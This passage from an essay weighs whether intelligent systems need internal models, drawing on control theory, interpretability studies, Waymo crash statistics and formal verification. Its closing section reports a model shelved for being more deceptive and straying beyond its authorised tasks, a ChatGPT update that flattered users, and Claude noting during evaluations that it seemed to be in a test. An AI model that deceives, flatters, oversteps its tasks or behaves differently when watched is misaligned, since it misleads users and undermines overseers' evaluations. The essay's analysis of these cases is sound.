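Control engineers have a better result of this kind. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*: a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

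Suppose a car on cruise control is climbing a hill that slows it by 1 km/h every second, and the controller adds 0.5 km/h of speed every second for each km/h the car is below the set speed. The car settles at 2 km/h below the set speed, where the two effects cancel. A controller ten times as strong would reduce the gap to 0.2 km/h, but no controller of this type could eliminate it.

Engineers eliminate the car's remaining speed error by adding an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the error and opens the throttle in proportion to that total. The total grows while the car is too slow and stops changing only when the speed is right, at which point the throttle supplies exactly the push the hill requires. The integrator is a very small internal model of the hill, because the hill's pull is constant and the integrator can hold any constant output once the error is zero. If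 the road rose and fell in regular waves, perfect control would require a component that oscillated at the same frequency.

The controller needs no model of the engine, the tyres or the driver. The internal model principle requires a model only of the process that generates the disturbance, and only for perfect regulation under certain conditions. In *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, the mathematician Eduardo Sontag calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems. He explains that some extra condition is always necessary, because a device whose output is stuck at zero has no error and no model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes one of the standard assumptions as hard to motivate.

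Sontag's own example is the receptors of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which react when the concentration of a chemical changes but return to their usual activity if the new concentration lasts. In the equations Sontag analyses, the total concentration of two forms of the receptor rises or falls at a rate proportional to the gap between current and usual activity. This total is an integrator, like the one in the cruise control, but it evolved rather than being designed from a theory of control.

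### Robots and steam governors

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Rodney Brooks (1991) took the opposite view of what intelligent machines need. He described mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them from layers that each linked sensors directly to movement, instead of having one part build a picture of the room and another plan a route through it. One layer might steer the robot away from nearby objects while another made it wander. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can sense its surroundings again instead of storing a description of them.

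In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar argument using the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. Watt's governor keeps the speed steady without any of these steps, and van Gelder suggested that thinking might be more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

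William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle does carry that information. For arms half a metre long that turn once a second, it is about 60 degrees from the vertical, and if the spindle slows by a tenth, it falls to about 52. But the angle only follows the present speed and does not predict anything, so it is at most a very limited kind of model.

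The governor also illustrates the internal model principle, because it has no integrator and does not regulate speed perfectly. Under a heavier load the valve must stay further open, which requires lower arms and therefore a slower engine. Mill owners could tolerate this. Brooks and van Gelder therefore have real examples of useful behaviour with little or no internal model, but the right action in these examples depends mainly on current conditions.

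### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, or world model. An agent here is anything that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A world model gives the probability of each next state for every combination of current state and action.

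The proof is a method for extracting these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot stands on a slippery floor, and "step right" succeeds with a probability that the questioner does not know. The questioner gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must try the step ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt, and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. Its first movement commits it to one of these alternatives. If the true probability is 70 per cent, the chances are:

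| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A competent robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 7, so the questioner can infer that the step succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With a thousand attempts, the switch would come at about 700 and the estimate would be much more precise. The questioner repeats this for every state and action without looking inside the robot.

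Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them. If an agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, and the goals have up to n successive parts, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.7 and an agent with half the best possible chance of success, this is about 31 percentage points when n is 10 and 3 when n is 1,000. So even a fairly unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

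Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. To reach a state immediately, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether its chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Brooks's robots are therefore not counterexamples to the theorem, at least to the extent that they only reacted to what was in front of them.

In a test, the team trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

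The proof assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change, and an agent that sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, provided that a randomising agent has more than half the best possible chance of success. The paper also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

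The theorem still assumes that the probabilities never change, which Landgrebe and Smith would reject for the real world. Richens and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to theirs. They write that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that the openness and complexity of real systems limit what anyone can learn. But they say that this holds for any agent, "natural or artificial". People do make plans with many steps in a changing world. Either they have acquired good enough models without anybody writing equations for them, or their actual competence requires less than the theorem demands. Neither possibility is a reason to think that machines in particular should fail.

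The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding that out requires changing the supposed model and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

### The board inside an Othello network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same kind as GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any enemy discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of the squares played, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which discs had turned over.

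After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory could not explain this, because the team trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it only on games that began with that move, and it predicted an illegal move about 0.02 per cent of the time.

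The team used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate network, which here took 512 numbers from inside the main one and learned to tell from them whether a given square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. A powerful probe might compute the board rather than find it in the network, so the team also tried probes on an untrained network. These were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so most of the information must have come from the training.

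The team then altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a changed disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. For boards that could occur in a real game, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team left the numbers alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network evidently used the board encoded in these numbers to predict moves, so it had an internal model in the full sense.

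The Othello result is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's description of a trained language model as a model of its sample texts, because no board appeared in the lists of moves. The description would fit only if it included whatever produced the texts. Landgrebe and Smith could reply, correctly, that Othello is a logic system with fixed rules.

The model is also less tidy than one a programmer would write. In 2024 other researchers examined the individual units of such a network and found that many followed local rules, each valid for a particular pattern of moves and discs. The network seems to build its representation of the board from many such rules.

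### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that adds on a "clock" of 113 numbers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers. It soon got all of these right but failed on nearly all the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After thousands more rounds of training on the same sums, it began to get the others right too.

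Nanda's team worked out the method by studying the network's parameters. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by trigonometry. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. The method uses only the cosine and sine of each angle:

- 7 has cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5;
- 8 has cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866.

The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, here 0.433 − 0.433 = 0. Its sine is the sum of two products, each angle's sine times the other's cosine, here 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

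The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. On the small clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, opposite, scores −1. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. The network widens the gap by using five clocks at once, on which each step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

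Removing these five waves from the network's calculations ruined its answers, while removing nearly everything else lowered its error. The team had not programmed any trigonometry, which most people would not think of using to add whole numbers. The network learned this exact method in training, and the team had to work out afterwards what it was.

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks of a slightly different design did the same sums by a different geometrical method, which starts from the midpoint between two points on the circle. In Rapaport's terms, the two kinds of network simulate each other without emulating each other.

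### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck permanently, and a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 on an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent had a memory and could run its internal calculation three times before each move. Its designers gave it no rules to search with, and unlike MuZero, it had no separate network for predicting what each move would do.

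Bush's team guessed that a plan would have to include, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They trained simple probes to read these from the agent's internal numbers, choosing between up, down, left, right and never. The probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the picture of the puzzle, and they often showed a whole route before the agent had taken its first step.

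These routes also developed in a way that looks like planning. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route changed if it led to a dead end. The plans improved when the agent had extra time to calculate before moving. To test whether the agent was following the plans, the team built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal numbers to favour the long route, which it usually took.

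The agent was trained by trial and error, rewarded only for results, and never told to plan. Its planning is close to what the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest, since Sokoban requires long sequences of steps. The experiment also goes beyond the theorem by showing that the agent uses what it has learned about the consequences of its moves.

### A street map with impossible streets

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that good predictions are not a reliable sign of a good model, although the Othello case might suggest otherwise. They trained networks on millions of lists of driving directions, derived from taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each list gave a starting point, a destination and the moves between them, such as north, east or south-west. The networks almost always produced a legal next move, and they found valid routes between most pairs of points that had not appeared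 together in the training data.

The team then tested directly whether the networks had a map. When two partial routes to the same destination reach the same junction, the same continuations are possible, so a network with an accurate map should treat the two routes alike. The networks often treated them differently. The team also reconstructed the map that best fitted the routes a network produced. It contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran at impossible angles or over other streets.

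The faults had practical effects when the team made the networks take detours by occasionally replacing their chosen move with another legal one. When this happened at only 1 per cent of moves, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A journey of 40 moves has a one in three chance of including at least one detour. If that was the typical length, a single detour was usually enough to stop the network from producing a valid route.

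A network trained on random walks through the city did much better on these tests. Shortest paths teach a map poorly because they omit most of the unusual turns a lost driver would need. Vafa's team found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests but one trained on games between strong players, who avoid most legal moves, did not.

### Orbits without gravity

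Vafa and another group of colleagues asked a harder question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far from the Sun feels a quarter of the pull. Newton's law also covers things that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as the tides and the path of a spacecraft.

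The team trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extended that data to new cases. A network that already represented forces should have needed only a few examples to predict the rest correctly.

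The network got the forces wrong. When the team searched for the formula that best described the network's forces, they found a complicated expression with no physical meaning, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines why this happened, notes that gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. That was enough data for the network to predict orbits very well, so predicting orbits evidently does not require Newton's law.

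On the probe, Othello networks also tended to extrapolate from new data according to which moves were legal next, so they treated different boards with the same legal moves as similar. This does not contradict Li's result, because a network can contain the whole board and still rely mostly on the part that matters for its training task. But this reliance can hurt its performance on other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that networks that scored better on the probe also did better after retraining on new tasks that depended on the same underlying state.

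### Models of the world and models of the mind

Landgrebe and Smith's distinction between logic systems and complex systems does not predict where networks learned good models. Networks learned good models of modular addition, Othello and Sokoban, which have fixed rules. But Manhattan's street map is also fixed, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves give planetary orbits as an example of something close to a logic system. Networks predicted well in both cases, but with a distorted model of the streets and without the law governing the orbits. In Manhattan and in one of the Othello comparisons, the quality of the model depended on the variety of the training data. Training produces as much of a model as helps with the task and the training data, which may be much less than a scientist would want.

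This gives the second reading some support. An agent that can reach many distant goals must encode a good deal about how its environment works, however it was trained. For simpler tasks, the required model may be as small as the running total kept by a cruise control. An incomplete model may also be enough until the environment changes, such as when a street is closed.

However, the theorem requires a model of the environment, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns a model of the human neurocognitive system. The Othello network contains a model of the board, but nothing suggests that it also contains a model of a player's brain. Conversation is less clear-cut, because other people are part of a speaker's environment, and a program with long-term aims in a conversation would have to predict their reactions. It could do so, as people do, without representing how neurons produce them.

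None of the builders had to supply these models in advance. Li's team could have written the rules of Othello in a few lines, but they withheld them from the network, and nobody on Nanda's team proposed the trigonometry. The researchers needed their own knowledge of the target to find the models and their errors. They had to specify what a probe should look for, and they needed the real map to see that a reconstructed street was impossible. Nobody has a comparable reference for a language model that advises people about their health or their marriages, so it is much harder to find out what sort of model it contains or where that model is wrong.

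## Whether a system can be relied on without a predictive model

Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot check whether its software contains an accurate model of pedestrians, so their trust must rest on something else. Landgrebe and Smith write, in a passage Rapaport quotes from their 2022 book, that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", and that such reliability is unattainable where complex systems are involved. This is the third reading of the modelling premise, that builders must have a model that predicts whether the finished system will meet its requirements.

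Rapaport replies that people are not perfect drivers either. Self-driving cars might have kinds of accident that human drivers never have, but he thinks the important question is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. If he is right, the requirement is an accident rate, which anyone can check without a proof by counting crashes and miles driven.

### The crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its own latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The analysis compares Waymo's crashes with those of all human drivers on non-freeway streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

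The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To address this, the researchers read accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 incidents that involved driverless Waymo cars.

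| Analysis and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85) |
| Waymo: any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85) |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99) |
| IIHS: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75) |
| IIHS: non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89) |

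The IIHS ranges come from the study, and the Waymo ranges are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. For serious injuries, those percentages imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against adds more uncertainty than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate it at 1.27. Waymo's estimate reflects the busy districts where its cars drive and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. The IIHS estimate covers the wider urban area and includes only police-recorded crashes. The rate for Waymo's cars in the city, 0.67, is a tenth of Waymo's human rate but about half of the IIHS rate, although the two analyses also count injuries differently.

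Injuries may also have fallen partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell just as much.

Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their result also applies only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Where Waymo's cars have driven, however, they comfortably meet Rapaport's standard without the proof that Landgrebe and Smith demanded.

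### What a clean record can prove

Fatal crashes are much rarer than injuries, and the evidence about them is correspondingly weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. To see how much this proves, suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

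(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A machine that has worked a thousand times without failing could still have a failure rate of about three in a thousand.

If each mile is treated as a trial, 50 million miles without a fatal crash give an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2. The car's record is therefore compatible with it being nearly three times as deadly as the average driver, and a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would have had about a one in three chance of achieving the same record. This method would have required about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that the car was less deadly than human drivers.

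In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation. Showing that cars were no deadlier than the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show before release that a car was safe enough.

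Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but its record is no longer free of fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but a count made regardless of fault includes it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

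The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that future trials will resemble past ones. Cars that run the same software can all fail at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo's mileage combines many versions of its software, so a new version begins with no miles of its own. None of the five cities has much snow. A good average doesn't show how a system will perform when conditions or software change, just as good scores on ordinary weather didn't show that some learned forecasters would fail on the strongest cyclones.

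Waymo therefore does not rely on mileage alone when it decides whether to release new software. It prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

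A simulator is a model that predicts how the car will behave, so the third reading correctly describes part of Waymo's practice. But the simulator only has to represent roads, vehicles and some typical human behaviour, and its predictions are useful without being proof.

### What a proof would need

Some researchers want more than tests for powerful AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described an approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

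- a specification, which states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable;
- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A simple braking system shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that a car must never hit a stationary obstacle. The world model contains four assumptions: the sensors detect every obstacle at 30 metres, the car never exceeds 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour), the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, and they then reduce the speed by at least 7 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is at most

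15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 19 metres.

A program that brakes fully as soon as an obstacle is within 20 metres will therefore always stop in time. The proof covers every permitted speed, which no number of test drives could do. It holds even if a neural network that nobody understands does the rest of the driving, as long as the braking program can override it.

On ice, the tyres might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need about 116 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but the world model would no longer match the road. The assumption that fails is about tyre friction, which Landgrebe and Smith gave as an example of something engineers test without a mathematical model.

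Researchers can also prove facts about a trained network directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units and took in five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft. The team proved that the networks gave suitable advice for every input in certain ranges, and found an input for which one network broke another requirement. They needed a precise definition of suitable advice, which was possible because the inputs were distances, speeds and angles, but they did not need a theory of how the networks had learned to give it.

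Such a statement is much harder to write for a chatbot. "Do not mislead the user" is not yet a specification, because a true sentence can mislead one reader and help another. The world model would have to describe how people react to what they read. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues more generally that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. His second claim is close to Landgrebe and Smith's premise B2, that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system, but Dickson uses it to argue against guarantees.

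Dalrymple and colleagues partially answer this by suggesting that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. The braking proof shows that the car will stop within 19 metres, but not exactly where. A model can also give probabilities or allow for several theories of how the world works. However, caution can make a system less useful. A car that always allowed for ice would have to drive very slowly even in summer, and a chatbot that had to be provably harmless to every possible reader might not be able to say anything useful.

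Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put the idea into practice with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In late 2025 the agency dropped a plan to fund separate training of AI systems for the programme, and prioritised mathematical tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. Proofs have since become much easier to write, because AI systems can now produce millions of lines that a computer can check. But a proof checker cannot verify that the specification matches what people meant, or that the world model is true. Dickson doubted these parts, and progress in mathematics does not supply them.

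### How developers find out what they have built

Developers of language models can predict some of a model's properties before training it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting a body of computer code. It had fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. This is a predictive model of the kind the third reading requires, but it predicts the wrong thing for most purposes. Two models with the same average error might differ greatly in how often they deceive their users.

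For such behaviour, developers mostly have to train the model and then test it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the release. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

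OpenAI built a powerful model without being able to predict whether it would meet the company's requirements. The third reading is therefore false as a claim about what people can build, though it is closer to the truth as a claim about what they can know in advance. A bridge designer who learned only after construction that the bridge could not carry traffic would have failed at an essential part of the job. Testing did serve its purpose, however, by preventing the model's release.

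Tests can also miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It withdrew the update within days.

By the 3/n rule, if a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Deliberate misuse increases the risk, because users do not choose their requests at random. If one request in a million gets past the safeguards, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a person who finds such a request can use it again and pass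 it on.

Test conversations may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overestimate how well it behaves in real use, and more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

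Training a model to behave well does not remove the problem. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internals of neural networks, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who corrects a fault in one kind of conversation therefore cannot assume that the correction will carry over to another. This evidence from people who build these systems strongly supports Landgrebe and Smith's worry about distribution shift.

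### Complexity as an argument against guarantees

This evidence bears on the suggestion in *Your Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that complexity rules out safety guarantees for AI, but not AI itself. The reviewer calls this a "Straussian reading" of the book, meaning one that looks for a hidden message, and expects intelligent systems to "forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". However, the reviewer also warns against drawing firm conclusions from long chains of uncertain claims.

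The suggestion avoids the weakest steps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, since it does not assume that engineers must copy the brain or model intelligence before they can build an intelligent system. It also fits what has happened since 2023, as developers have built much more capable systems and still learn about their behaviour largely by testing them.

But "forever" is too strong, as "never" was in the original argument. By Landgrebe and Smith's own definitions, a trained network is a logic system, so their claim that complex systems defy prediction applies to the people and institutions the network deals with, not to the network itself. The halting problem does not support the reviewer's claim either, because engineers can choose to build programs for which a proof is possible.

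Some useful guarantees also do not require a model of people. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system called seL4 meet their specification. Engineers can use such a core to stop a program from accessing files without permission, however sophisticated the program is. This guarantee still depends on a model of the computer, and the original proof did not cover timing. In 2018 researchers showed that programs could extract secret data from tiny differences in how long a processor took to complete operations.

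A guarantee about files or brakes is also much narrower than a guarantee of good behaviour. An AI agent with permission to send email can deceive somebody without breaking any access rule. To rule out deception in advance, its developers would need to predict what it will write and how the reader will respond. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model people well enough for this, their argument gives little support to the reassurance in their book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.
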